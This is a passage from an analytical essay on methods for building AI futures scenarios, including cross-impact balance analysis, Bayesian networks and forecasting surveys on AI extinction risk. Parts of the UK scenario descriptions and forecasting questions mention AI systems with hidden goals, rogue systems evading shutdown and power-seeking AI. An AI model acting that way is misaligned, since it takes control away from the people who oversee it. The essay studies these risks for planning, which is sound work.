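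The excluded combination did not clearly occur in 2025, because the public evidence does not establish the purpose. Secret projects could change that conclusion. The reason for the exclusion has held up less well. The US government restricted China's access to advanced AI chips on national-security grounds in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The prospect of military uses and the fear of falling behind were enough to prompt this, without evidence that AI was accelerating its own development.

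The team's own Arms Race scenario also follows this route. In the second half of 2026, an American company shows officials a model that can find unknown security flaws in widely used software. The president sets up a secret partnership between government and the leading AI companies, and China forms its own consortium in response. AI dramatically accelerates the American project only from late 2027. Even in Take-off, where progress is faster, R&D does not reach triple speed until 2027, so the state projects in Arms Race almost certainly begin before that threshold, and the scenario includes about a year of the rivalry that the team had called unrealistic.

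The team could reply that Arms Race does not break the rule, because its combinations record whether something happens at any point in a scenario, not in what order, and Arms Race ends up with both rivalry and automated AI R&D. That is a fair defence of the scenario, but it doesn't justify the rule. If a race can begin without automated R&D, it can also continue without it, for example if AI progress stalls or a war over Taiwan cuts off the supply of chips. In Ritchey's notation, rivalry without automated R&D should therefore be marked K, for "possible but doubtful", instead of X, which would restore 42 combinations.

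### The British scenarios for 2030

The Centre used morphological analysis, and says that the UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) further validated that choice by using it too. Their shared choice shows that the method is practical, but not that either team excluded the right futures. The British team wrote its scenarios quickly in 2023 for that year's AI Safety Summit, with advice from more than 70 experts.

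It began with 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five clusters (capability, access, safety, use and the geopolitical context) instead of dropping most of them. Clustering keeps every topic but treats the topics within a cluster as if they changed together. For instance, at the "safe" end of the safety scale, developers understand how their models work and the models follow widely accepted values, though one could happen without the other.

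The team gave each of the five uncertainties two extreme outcomes, making 2⁵ = 32 combinations. It then tested each outcome against the outcomes of the other uncertainties (40 pairs) and eliminated the combinations it found particularly implausible or incoherent. That left 13. The experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and interesting, so eight futures that had passed the plausibility test went unused. The team then scored the chosen five from 1 to 5 on factors such as access, where a high score means that many people can obtain and run advanced AI.

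| Uncertainty | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI "Wild West" | AI Disappoints | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI Disrupts the Workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Capability | 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Global cooperation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Both scenarios with open access score low on safety, while all three with controlled access score 4 or 5. The set therefore contains no future in which AI is open and safe, and none in which a few companies control unsafe AI. The methodology chapter does not list the rejected pairs, so readers can't tell whether the team ruled these out as implausible or the experts voted for other scenarios. The Centre published its four rules, so others can find and correct the mistakes in them.

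The British team is clearer about why none of its original scenarios is mostly favourable or scores above 3 for global cooperation. The Government Office for Science explains that it avoided benign futures because it wanted to test policies against difficult conditions and had assumed no new action by the UK government. It adds that this does not make a more positive future implausible. Its 2026 update includes a scenario called Augmented Growth, in which AI is mostly secure, allied countries agree on safety standards, and cooperation scores 5.

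The update also pairs concentrated control of AI with unsafe systems, a combination missing from the first set. In its most extreme scenario, the US controls access to the leading systems, but those systems have hidden goals and are already embedded in critical infrastructure. An official who had used only the first set might have concluded that limiting control of AI to a few actors also keeps it safe.

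Another of the 2026 scenarios, Open Frontier, comes close to two of the futures that the Centre's team excluded. In it, AI progress slows after 2028, and AI systems speed up AI research without fully automating it. Alignment still matters greatly, because rogue systems gather resources and evade attempts to shut them down. The US and China lead rival blocs, and a conflict in East Asia restricts the supply of computing power. The rivalry helps cause the slowdown, whereas the Centre's team had considered only whether fast progress would cause the rivalry. The match is not exact, because GO-Science does not say whether AI research has reached triple speed or how much the two governments are spending. But a second team, using much the same method, considered a very similar future plausible enough to publish.

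The update has its own gap, because none of its scenarios combines very capable AI with low adoption. GO-Science generally assumes that more capable AI will be more widely used, but it concedes that legal, cultural or organisational barriers could keep adoption low, in which case fewer people might lose their jobs. The 2023 set included such a future, Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scores 5 for capability and only 2 for use. In the 2026 set, adoption scores 4 or 5 in the two scenarios with moderate capability, and an arms race speeds it up in the most capable one. A department that tests its employment policy only against the new scenarios will not find out how the policy performs if employers are slow to use very capable AI.

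## What changes when influences are scored instead of pairs being allowed or forbidden?

The Centre for Future Generations ruled out escalating US-China rivalry without automated AI R&D, although fear of military uses can also push governments into a race. A rule that forbids a pair cannot take such an influence into account. In cross-impact balance analysis (CIB), experts instead score how strongly each value promotes or hinders each value of the other parameters, and a computer adds up the scores to find the consistent combinations.

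### How the scores work

*Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) sets out the mathematics of cross-impact balance analysis (CIB), which Weimer-Jehle developed in Stuttgart in 2001. A cross-consistency assessment (CCA) needs one verdict per pair of values, but CIB needs two scores, one for each direction of influence. This is because a treaty may slow AI progress even if slow progress doesn't make a treaty more likely. Scoring both directions doubles the number of judgments, so Kilian and colleagues' list would need 1,962 scores instead of 981 verdicts.

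The scores usually run from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes), with 0 for no direct influence. For a combination (*v*₁, …, *v*ₖ), the computer works out a sum for every value *l* of every parameter *j*:

*S*ⱼ(*l*) = Σ *C*ᵢⱼ(*v*ᵢ, *l*), for all *i* ≠ *j*.

Here *C*ᵢⱼ(*v*ᵢ, *l*) is the score for the influence of parameter *i*'s chosen value on value *l* of parameter *j*. The combination is consistent if *S*ⱼ(*v*ⱼ) ≥ *S*ⱼ(*l*) for every *j* and *l*, which means that each chosen value's sum must be at least as high as that of any other value of the same parameter. A combination can therefore be free of contradiction and still not be consistent in this sense.

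Some scoring mistakes do not affect which combinations survive. For example, a judge can score the influence of fast progress one point too high for both high and low rivalry, because only the difference between the two scores counts. A judge who rates everything too highly therefore does not distort the result. Doubling all the scores that affect one parameter changes nothing either, so experts on rivalry and experts on treaties do not need a common scale. But judges do have to get the relative strength of different influences on the same parameter right, such as whether rivalry does more to prevent a treaty than fast progress does to encourage one.

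### Five people forming an opinion

Weimer-Jehle's example has five people who can each approve of a proposal, reject it or have no opinion, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Tom thinks highly of Helen, who listens only to Ray. Ray listens to Helen but also likes to oppose Max. Max listens to Tom and Nancy, and gives Nancy more weight. Nancy pays some attention to Max, and to Helen only when Helen approves.

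Suppose that Ray and Helen approve the proposal, Nancy and Max reject it, and Tom has no opinion. Helen's approval scores +3 for Tom approving, and Max's rejection scores −2, so approval gets a sum of +1. Having no opinion gets 0 and rejection gets −1. The combination fails because Tom should approve, since approval has the highest sum. It also fails because Nancy rejects the proposal even though approval has the higher sum for her.

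Only 2 of the 243 combinations pass. In one, Nancy and Max approve and the other three reject. In the other, nobody has an opinion. That combination passes because of ties. When Tom and Nancy have no opinion, they don't influence Max, so all three of his options score 0. A value can pass without positive support, as long as no rival value has more support.

Tom and Ray hold the same opinion in both surviving combinations, although neither influences the other directly. Ray influences Helen, and Helen influences Tom, so Weimer-Jehle presents the match as a correlation produced by indirect influence. Two combinations are very few for a correlation, because any two people who both change their opinion from one combination to the other will either agree in both or disagree in both. The path through Helen is better evidence that the match is not a coincidence. Nobody had to enter a link between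 Ray and Tom in the table, because it follows from scores that the judges gave separately.

### Eight AI futures

The same arithmetic applies to a small AI example with invented scores. It has three parameters with two values each: progress (fast or slow), rivalry between the leading countries (high or low), and a treaty limiting AI (yes or no). The table gives the scores for fast progress, high rivalry and a treaty. The opposite value always gets the same score with the opposite sign, so fast progress has a score of +2 for high rivalry and −2 for low rivalry.

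| Influence of | on fast progress | on high rivalry | on a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast progress | | +2 | +1 |
| slow progress | | −1 | −1 |
| high rivalry | +2 | | −3 |
| low rivalry | −1 | | +2 |
| a treaty | −2 | −2 | |
| no treaty | +1 | +1 | |

The combination of fast progress, high rivalry and no treaty is kept because all three values score higher than their alternatives. Fast progress gets +2 from high rivalry and +1 from the lack of a treaty, for a total of +3, while slow progress gets −3. High rivalry also gets +3. A treaty gets +1 from fast progress and −3 from high rivalry, for a total of −2, so "no treaty" gets +2.

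The next table does the same for all eight combinations. Because the signs are opposite, a chosen value passes if its sum is zero or more. The last column shows how far the worst value falls short of its rival.

| Progress | Rivalry | Treaty | Sum for chosen progress | Sum for chosen rivalry | Sum for chosen treaty value | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast | high | no | +3 | +3 | +2 | none |
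| slow | low | yes | +3 | +3 | +1 | none |
| slow | low | no | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| fast | high | yes | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 |
| fast | low | yes | −3 | 0 | +3 | 6 |
| fast | low | no | 0 | −3 | −3 | 6 |
| slow | high | no | −3 | 0 | +4 | 6 |
| slow | high | yes | 0 | −3 | −4 | 8 |

Two of the eight futures survive, a race without a treaty and a calm world with one. Both go against one of the direct scores. Fast progress makes a treaty slightly more likely (+1), perhaps because it alarms people, yet the surviving future with fast progress has no treaty. This is because fast progress also promotes rivalry, which hinders a treaty much more strongly than fast progress directly promotes one.

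This is why judges should score only direct influences, as in a CCA. If a judge scored the influence of fast progress on a treaty as −2 because fast progress leads to rivalry, the computer would count the effect of rivalry twice. Judges are less tempted to make this mistake in CIB, because the arithmetic accounts for indirect effects.

Adding up scores can also represent some conditions that a table of forbidden pairs cannot. Suppose a treaty comes about if and only if there has been a serious accident and rivalry is low. A CCA group could forbid a treaty without an accident and a treaty with high rivalry, but no forbidden pair would require a treaty only when both conditions are met. In Weimer-Jehle's way of scoring such a case, an accident and low rivalry each get +1 for a treaty and the absence of either gets −2, so the sum is positive only when both are present.

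He also proves that CIB can represent any system with a finite number of states, though it may need extra parameters. It needs them for the earlier case of three developers who cannot all hold more than 40 per cent of the world's computing power. No set of scores for those three parameters alone rules out the impossible combination and keeps the other seven.

### Possible but not self-supporting

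The combination of slow progress, low rivalry and no treaty does not survive, because low rivalry promotes a treaty (+2) more than slow progress hinders one (−1). Yet the three values can occur together. They describe the 1990s fairly well, when AI advanced slowly, countries were not racing to build it and no treaty limited it. A CCA group would have had no reason to reject any pair of them. If the group had ruled out only the strongest conflict, high rivalry with a treaty, six of the eight combinations would have survived.

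The difference arises because CIB keeps a combination only if the influences among its values don't push any of them to change. *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*, an introduction by the Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, describes the method as a way to identify "possible stable futures". A planner who treats the remaining combinations as a list of everything that could happen will miss futures that are possible but unstable.

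A defender of CIB could blame the scores, and better ones would solve part of the problem. Governments rarely negotiate over a technology that hardly matters yet, so slow progress should perhaps have a score of −3 for a treaty. With that change, CIB would keep the 1990s and discard the calm world with a treaty. Checking scores against the past is an easy test, and the original scores in this example fail it. But a treaty can take ten years to negotiate even when everything favours it, and for those ten years the world is in a combination that CIB discards.

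Sometimes no combination is stable. If the group drops rivalry from the example and keeps the other scores, the rule rejects all four remaining combinations of progress and treaty. Fast progress prompts a treaty, the treaty slows progress, slow progress lets the treaty lapse, and without a treaty progress speeds up again. The world would keep cycling through combinations that the rule rejects. Weimer-Jehle's mathematics covers such cycles, but a group that looks only at the list of consistent combinations would find it empty. The choice of parameters also matters a great deal here, since adding rivalry is enough to produce two stable futures.

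### Keeping near-misses

A group can be less strict by keeping every combination whose inconsistency, on Weimer-Jehle's measure, is within a chosen limit, instead of insisting on zero. A parameter's inconsistency is how far the score of its chosen value falls below that of its best value, and a combination's inconsistency is the largest of these shortfalls. In the five-person combination that failed, Tom falls short by 1 and Nancy by 2, so the combination's inconsistency is 2.

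In the AI example, a limit of 2 brings back the combination of slow progress, low rivalry and no treaty. A limit of 4 also brings back a treaty during a race, which resembles Cold War arms control. The remaining four combinations fall short by 6 or more.

No formula gives the right limit, but the precision of the scores offers some guidance. If slow progress had a score of −2 for a treaty instead of −1, the sums for "treaty" and "no treaty" would tie, and both calm worlds would survive. Few experts could justify choosing −1 over −2, so a group should not discard a future over that difference. Larger models need more tolerance because each sum adds more scores (13 in a model with 14 parameters), and small errors in them can accumulate. The limit also depends on the scale, because doubling all the scores doubles every shortfall.

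Another option is to rank the combinations and keep as many as the group can use. Climate researchers did this with 13 parameters, basing the scores on interviews with 19 experts. They ranked about 1.5 million combinations by consistency and continued with the top 1,000. This keeps the number manageable, but the cut-off depends on the group's capacity, so the combination ranked 1,001 may still be plausible.

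Kemp-Benedict, Carlsen and Kartha (2019), in *Large-scale scenarios as ‘boundary conditions’*, instead use a threshold to test which consistent combinations would withstand a disturbance. Their hypothetical model of the world has three trade regimes, three security stances and four levels of economic performance, which makes 36 combinations, of which four are consistent. They then let each parameter move to a value whose sum is up to three points worse, and followed the scores to see where the system settled. Two futures with stagnation and nationalist trade turned into each other, as did two with moderate growth and more open trade, so merging each pair left two broad scenarios. A threshold can therefore enlarge or shrink the set, depending on whether the group uses it to admit near-misses or to test the combinations that are already consistent.

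In the AI example, two scenarios survive. Every value in the race scenario beats its rival by at least 4 points, while the treaty in the calm world leads by only 2. On these scores, a disturbance that would end the treaty could leave the race unchanged.

### What happens on the way

Unstable combinations matter most during a transition, which CIB models in a simple way with a procedure called succession. The computer takes an inconsistent combination, switches each failing value to the one with the highest sum, recalculates, and repeats until nothing changes or the sequence starts to repeat. In Weimer-Jehle's five-person example, succession takes five steps to get from the failed combination to the one where Nancy and Max approve.

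The outcome can depend on which parameter changes first. Suppose AI progress is fast, rivalry is still low and there is no treaty. The scores favour both a treaty and high rivalry. If diplomats act first, they get a treaty, the treaty slows progress, and the world settles into the calm future. If rivalry rises first, the world is already in the stable race, and no treaty follows. If both change at once, the treaty appears and then collapses under the rivalry. Weimer-Jehle describes several rules for the order of changes and notes that they all lead to the same set of consistent combinations. However, different rules can lead from the same starting point to different combinations in that set.

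The discarded combination may therefore be the most useful of the eight for a planner, because it is the one where quick diplomacy decides the outcome. A list of only the two end states would show her the good and bad outcomes, but not when she could still choose between them.

Steps in succession have no set length, so one could take a month or twenty years. *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans* (2023) proposes applying CIB to several periods in turn. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026), an energy study that took its scores from language models, covers 2025 to 2050 and allows for shocks that disturb the sums within a period. Extensions like these suit AI better than the basic method does if the main concern is the next few years. But they require judges to say how influences change over time, which is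 much harder than scoring them once.

### What the IPCC's scenario writers overlooked

The best-known test of CIB on existing scenarios used the 40 emissions scenarios that the IPCC published in 2000. Six modelling teams produced them from four storylines about population, the economy and technology. The IPCC called them all "equally valid" and gave them no probabilities. Vanessa Schweizer, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, checked whether they were equally consistent. She broke the storylines down into judgements about how one trend affects another, then used CIB to find which combinations of trends fit those judgements.

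The scenarios were not equally consistent. Schweizer writes in *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report* that some described self-reinforcing trends, while others described unstable or transitional states. She concluded that the scenarios were not equally plausible as accounts of the long term. That qualification matters because a shift away from fossil fuels is a transition, so a method that favours settled states will tend to give it a lower score, even when policymakers are trying to bring it about.

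A scenario can look inconsistent simply because a parameter that would stabilize it is missing or its influence is scored too low. The scenarios with the lowest carbon dioxide emissions, a group called A1T, became much more consistent when Schweizer strengthened the influence of global environmental policy on the energy system. She recommended including energy and emissions policy as separate parameters.

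Schweizer also found futures that were largely missing from the IPCC's set of scenarios. Some highly carbon-intensive combinations were perfectly consistent, and they stayed so when she varied the judgements. Their emissions could exceed any in the IPCC's set, although that set did include one fossil-intensive group. She and Elmar Kriegler published the analysis in 2012 as *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*. The paper takes up the criticism that authors who write storylines in the usual way, without a proper check on consistency, may consider too narrow a range of futures.

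When Schweizer wrote her report, global emissions had been following the highest rates the IPCC had considered, and she pointed out that her results fitted this. The match ended when growth in fossil fuel emissions slowed from about 3 per cent a year in the 2000s to about 1 per cent in the 2010s. The finding that the IPCC's set had a gap still holds, because a planner in 2000 would have been right to consider such a future. But the slowdown shows that a combination can be perfectly consistent and robust without being a good forecast.

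### Scoring the AI futures

There appears to be no CIB study of transformative AI or of an AI race. ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, the page of the Stuttgart group behind the method, lists energy, climate and sustainability research as typical fields. Recent work, such as Song, Zhang and Lu's *Using Cross-Impact Balance Analysis to Quantify the Internal Consistency of Energy Transition*, is still in those fields. The method isn't limited to them, since a parameter can be a policy or a business strategy as easily as a source of energy.

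The Centre for Future Generations' list would be a practical place to start. Its nine yes-or-no parameters form 72 directed links. If opposite values get scores with opposite signs, each link needs two scores, making 144 in all, about as many judgements as Ritchey's rescue-service group made.

The disputed rule about rivalry would then become a score that other influences could offset. Suppose the absence of automated AI R&D has the strongest negative score for rivalry, −3. If a narrow US lead has +2 and the lack of a treaty +1, the sum is 0 and escalating rivalry is allowed. The Centre's team could still argue that the narrow lead has a weaker effect, and critics could cite the 2022 US chip restrictions as evidence that it has a stronger one. They would be disagreeing about the size of particular influences, and the computer would show which futures depend on those sizes.

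## Can dependencies be kept as probabilities instead of exclusions?

CIB weighs influences against each other, but it still either accepts or rejects each combination. A group that wants to keep every combination can instead give each one a probability, which will be very low for most of them.

To do this, the group needs conditional probabilities. The probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is the share of the futures with A that also have B. Suppose an analyst gives automated AI R&D a 50 per cent chance. She gives escalating rivalry a 50 per cent chance if AI R&D is automated and a 10 per cent chance if it isn't. Rivalry without automated R&D then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 per cent, whereas the Centre for Future Generations' rule makes it zero.

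In the analyst's invented numbers, rivalry escalates in 30 per cent of futures, and nobody automates AI R&D in a sixth of those. If she sees rivalry escalate, she should still allow a one-in-six chance that nobody will automate AI R&D, but the Centre's rule would require her to treat automation as certain.

### From two parameters to many

The chain rule extends this to any number of parameters:

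P(*v*₁, *v*₂, …, *v*ₖ) = P(*v*₁) × P(*v*₂ | *v*₁) × … × P(*v*ₖ | *v*₁, …, *v*ₖ₋₁).

The rule holds for any order of the parameters and any dependencies between them, but it can require a very large number of probabilities. With four yes-or-no parameters, the last one needs a probability for each of the eight combinations of the first three, and the total is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15. Kilian and colleagues' list would need 15,116,543, one fewer than its number of combinations.

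A Bayesian network reduces the number by letting each parameter depend directly on only a few others, called its parents. An arrow runs from each parent to the child, and the formula becomes

P(*v*₁, …, *v*ₖ) = product of P(*v*ᵢ | parents of *v*ᵢ), for all *i*.

If each of the four parameters depends only on the one before it, the group needs 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 probabilities. If every parameter in Kilian and colleagues' list had the two before it as parents, the list would need 311, less than a third of the 981 verdicts in a CCA. But each added yes-or-no parent doubles the number of probabilities a parameter needs, so a yes-or-no parameter with ten such parents needs 1,024.

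The saving comes from the arrows the group leaves out. By leaving one out, the group claims that once a parameter's parents are known, the other earlier parameters provide no further information about it. The arrows can't form a loop. If fast progress prompts a treaty and the treaty slows progress, the group has to split them by date, for example into progress by 2028, a treaty by 2030 and progress by 2032.

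### Four parameters and sixteen futures

A scenario for the next decade might answer four yes-or-no questions: Is AI progress fast? Do the leading countries race? Do governments take over the leading projects? Do those projects keep their safety findings secret? If the answers are independent and yes is as likely as no for every question, each of the 16 combinations has a probability of 1/16, or 0.0625.

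Now suppose the possible answers to the first question are still equally likely, but each later answer matches the one before it with probability 0.9. A combination's probability then depends only on how many times the answer changes along the chain.

| Changes of answer | Combinations | Probability of each | Probability together |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 0.3645 | 0.729 |
| one | 6 | 0.0405 | 0.243 |
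| two | 6 | 0.0045 | 0.027 |
| three | 2 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |

Two combinations, all yes and all no, account for 72.9 per cent of the probability. In one of the two least likely combinations, progress is slow, countries race anyway, governments leave the projects in private hands, and the projects keep their findings secret.

Entropy measures how much uncertainty remains:

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, over all combinations.

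The entropy is 4 bits for 16 equally likely combinations and about 2.4 bits here. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of scenarios, which is the number of equally likely combinations that would leave a planner just as uncertain. That number falls from 16 to about 5.3. How many scenarios to write still depends on how much of the probability the planner wants to cover. Two combinations cover 73 per cent, and eight cover 97 per cent.

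The example also shows how much probability exclusions would discard. A judge who thinks a 90 per cent match is strong enough for an X would reject both mismatched pairs at each of the three links. Each rejected pair has a probability of only 0.05, but the six exclusions leave only the two uniform combinations and discard 27 per cent of the probability. With fourteen yes-or-no parameters in the same kind of chain, they would discard 75 per cent, so a group can rule out most of what it believes could happen through exclusions that each look reasonable.

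### When an unlikely future is worth keeping

The least likely combination has a probability of 0.0005, or one in 2,000. Whether a planner can drop it depends on how she would prepare for it. Suppose that preparing costs €1 million and would prevent all the damage. On average, that is worth doing only if the damage would exceed €2 billion, so she can drop the combination if the damage would be smaller. She can also drop a combination that would do much more damage if her preparations for another scenario already cover it.

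She should leave a wide margin, because the 0.0005 is a product of several guesses. If each answer differs from the one before it with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, the figure becomes 0.004, eight times as high, and the smallest damage that would justify preparing falls to €250 million. Excluding the combination sets its probability to zero, so no amount of damage could justify preparing.

A fixed probability cut-off for individual combinations doesn't work either, because almost every combination in a list as long as Kilian and colleagues' could fall below it. The planner needs to look at the total probability of the combinations she drops and at the worst futures among them.

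### A map of 26 parameters

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (Clarke et al., 2022) maps the main disputes about catastrophic risk from AI in a much larger network. It expands an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, using published work and conversations with experts. In his review for Convergence Analysis, Katzke counts 26 main parameters, each with its own sub-parameters. Even if each of the 26 had only two values, there would be about 67 million combinations. If no parameter depended directly on more than three others, 191 probabilities would be enough to calculate how likely each combination is.

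The map runs from general arguments about intelligence, through the routes to advanced AI and the speed of its later growth, to the ways people could lose control of it. An arrow means that learning about one parameter changes the probability of another, whether or not the first causes the second. For example, whether advanced AI behaves like an agent affects whether it would try to redesign itself, which affects how fast a takeoff could be.

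Clarke and colleagues' software accepts probabilities, but the project postponed collecting them from experts. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, a post by members of the team, explains that experts did not agree on what the terms mean. One example is "mesa-optimizer", roughly a trained AI system that has come to pursue an objective of its own. Researchers define it differently, so their forecasts of whether mesa-optimizers will emerge would answer different questions.

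The team therefore started with pile sorting, a technique from anthropology in which an expert sorts cards labelled with terms into groups and explains the choices aloud. When the team wrote the post, its members had tried this only among themselves. They also planned to include "meta-uncertainties" that a CCA table has no place for, such as the chance that the map itself is wrong, and to trust the map's results less accordingly.

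Katzke likes that a strategy can enter the map directly, as a change to one parameter. But he calls the method "relatively fragile", because it takes a lot of work at the start, all of which has to be right. He doubts that a simple diagram can capture events this complex and unprecedented, and adds that safety engineers have moved from simple cause and effect towards the study of complex systems.

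The comparison with safety engineering doesn't quite fit, because the arrows do not have to represent causes. His worry about getting the structure right is harder to answer. Leaving out an arrow makes a strong claim, and people looking at a map mostly notice the arrows that are present. If the analyst in the four-parameter example left out all three arrows, she would give each uniform future a probability of 0.0625 instead of 0.3645, which is too low by a factor of almost six. A CCA group takes a similar risk whenever it leaves a block blank, so this risk is not a reason to prefer exclusions.

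### Which events change a forecast of extinction?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) did collect numbers, but for far fewer questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a simplified Bayesian network in which each event makes the next one more or less likely by some factor. Every tree ended with the question of whether AI will cause human extinction (a world population below 5,000) by 2100.

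They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Participants first estimated the risk of extinction, then named events that would greatly change their estimate. They usually named one event for each of three dates between now and 2100, and each event had to be at least 10 per cent likely. FRI's staff turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions with exact conditions.

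Eight superforecasters gave snap judgements on all 75, at about a minute each. The researchers used these and other ratings to pick 13 questions for a longer survey, including two from public forecasting sites, and later added more. For each question, respondents estimated the likelihood of the event and the risk of extinction if it happened. Eleven experts each answered a few of the questions. Their average estimate of the risk was 17 per cent, while the superforecasters' was 0.25 per cent.

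McCaslin and colleagues combined the answers into a measure called value of information, which is how much of a person's uncertainty about extinction would disappear, on average, if they learned whether an event happened. An event that would change the forecast a lot still scores low if it is very unlikely. The table gives averages for six of the events. A factor of 2 means the event would double the risk.

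| Event | Superforecasters: factor | Superforecasters: uncertainty removed | Experts: factor | Experts: uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems cut many people off from their money, votes or free movement | 13.4 | 3.55% | 1.9 | 1.26% |
| By 2050, developers have to shut down an AI that seeks power | 2.4 | 1.59% | 1.4 | 3.00% |
| By 2030, specialists think extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and cheap | 1.9 | 1.37% | 0.8 | 0.18% |
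| By 2070, AI investment is high but safety is poor | 1.3 | 0.54% | 4.2 | 10.19% |
| By 2070, no aligned AGI exists | 0.8 | 0.37% | 1.5 | 14.71% |
| By 2030, the US and China are in an AI arms race, or no company dominates | 1.0 | 0.26% | 1.1 | 0.37% |

The question about an arms race hardly changed either group's forecast of extinction, although most AI scenario studies make rivalry a separate parameter. The question's wording may explain part of this, since the answer is also yes if private investment is very high and no company dominates. Rivalry could also greatly affect trade or war without changing anyone's forecast of extinction.

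The two groups disagreed about the direction of some effects. A world without aligned AGI in 2070 worried the experts but slightly reassured the superforecasters. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took it as a sign that no AGI of any kind would exist. If so, the two groups interpreted the same event differently because of their beliefs about a third parameter, the timeline.

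These are some of the data Katzke wanted when he asked whether experts converge on conditional questions. They give little support to the hope that people who disagree about the future will agree about how one thing leads to another. But the samples are tiny, and within each group, no difference in value between questions was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All the questions are also about extinction, not about links such as the one between early AGI and weak regulation.

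A scenario builder could still use the measure to choose parameters before combining them. Among questions for 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular AI questions from forecasting sites. Some gap is expected because FRI, unlike the sites, was looking for informative questions, but it suggests that the parameters people discuss most are not always the ones that matter most to a decision.

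### A fifth of the risk in 3 per cent of the futures

Seven of the superforecasters also took a survey that closely resembles the four-parameter example. It asked four yes-or-no questions, and respondents assigned probabilities totalling 100 per cent to the 16 combinations of answers. They then estimated the risk of extinction in each combination. The average risk was 0.94 per cent, higher than in the earlier survey because two people had raised their estimates. The estimated risk was 10.7 times as high if all four events occurred and 0.3 times as high if none did.

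In one pair of events, extinction-level pathogens are feasible and AI systems accidentally kill more than a million people, after which the world fails to respond effectively. The superforecasters gave this pair a probability of 2.82 per cent, and an extinction risk of 6.21 per cent if both events occurred. Multiplying the two gives 0.175 per cent, so a group that excluded the pair as too unlikely would leave out nearly a fifth of the total extinction risk of 0.94 per cent.

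The respondents do not seem to have thought that one of these events makes the other much more likely. In the earlier surveys, they gave the two events average probabilities of 39 and 6 per cent, so the chance of both happening would be 2.3 per cent if the events were unrelated. The comparison is rough because the researchers averaged the figures in different ways. Still, it suggests that a planner can need a combination of two events that are almost unrelated.

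In a more extreme case, one superforecaster gave a probability of only 0.5 per cent to AI systems cutting many people off from their money, votes or movement, but would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1 to 10 per cent if that happened. Half of this person's total risk estimate therefore came from scenarios in which this happens. Their answer also explains most of the factor of 13.4 in the table, since the other seven superforecasters barely changed their estimates on average.

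The interviews' 10 per cent minimum would probably have screened out an event like this. The minimum makes sense when searching for informative questions, because people seldom learn anything from an event that almost never happens, but it is a poor rule for choosing which disasters to prepare for.

### Chains with numbers and maps without them

Few models from 2025 or 2026 seem to quantify the links between AI parameters. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that work on catastrophic AI risk usually leaves uncertainty implicit in a narrative or a set of scenarios. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) used fault trees, diagrams that trace a disaster back to the failures that could combine to cause it. It argued that these diagrams could guide action even without numbers.

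When analysts do give probabilities, they often give them for a single chain of premises. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a thesis on automating models like Clarke and colleagues', presents Joseph Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI as six premises with a probability for each. Six yes-or-no premises form 64 combinations. Six probabilities are enough to calculate how likely it is that every premise is true, but a complete distribution over the combinations requires 63. A planner can use such a chain to estimate the likelihood of the catastrophe, but can learn very little from it about the other 63 futures.

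*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) also multiplies a series of conditional probabilities, and it discusses whether the method is a trick that always gives a low answer. Its probabilities assume a world already on track for transformative AGI, which builds chip factories and power plants much faster than ours but also runs a higher risk of disruption by war or regulation. As a check, the paper applies the same method to 2100 and gets about 41 per cent.

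The check shows that multiplying probabilities does not necessarily give an answer close to zero, but it cannot show whether the probabilities for 2043 are properly conditional. Failing to condition them properly is the easiest mistake to make in such a chain, and the analyst made it in the four-parameter example by leaving out the arrows.

### Effort and error compared with exclusions

A network can need fewer judgements than a CCA, but each one is harder. FRI asked its forecasters to spend about 20 minutes on each question, and at that pace the 311 probabilities for fourteen parameters would take about 100 hours. FRI also found that experts who were willing to be interviewed were much less willing to supply the numbers afterwards. The *Preface* to the thesis on automation calls the original mapping project "arduously manual", even though that project had not reached the stage of collecting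 probabilities.

People also find conditional probabilities confusing. At first, FRI's forecasters often gave answers that made extinction together with some event more likely than extinction alone, which broke the same limit as Kilian and colleagues' averages did. The survey software detected this and asked them to revise. Probabilities at least allow such a check, but arithmetic can't show that a judge was wrong to exclude a pair.

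A mistaken X removes a future from the list, whereas a mistaken 0.1 keeps it there with the wrong weight, which someone can correct when new evidence arrives. But probabilities can look more exact than they are, and small errors grow along a chain. With fourteen parameters, lowering the chance of each match from 0.9 to 0.85 cuts the probability of the two uniform combinations from 25 to 12 per cent.

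A group can exclude some pairs and keep others as probabilities. It can give a probability of zero to contradictions, such as low capability with a fast takeoff, and rough probabilities to expectations, such as the Centre's view of rivalry. If its members cannot agree whether rivalry without automated AI R&D has a 5 or a 20 per cent chance, they can calculate the results for both. They need to settle the disagreement only if the two figures lead to different plans.

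## How far can the judgements behind the exclusions be trusted?

Exclusions, influence scores and conditional probabilities all start from someone's opinion about how two things go together. Recording that opinion in more detail doesn't correct it. There seems to be little direct evidence on how often separate groups agree about the same pairs, or on how a group's judgements change after it has made a few hundred of them. General research on expert judgement, along with some arithmetic, gives an idea of what could go wrong.

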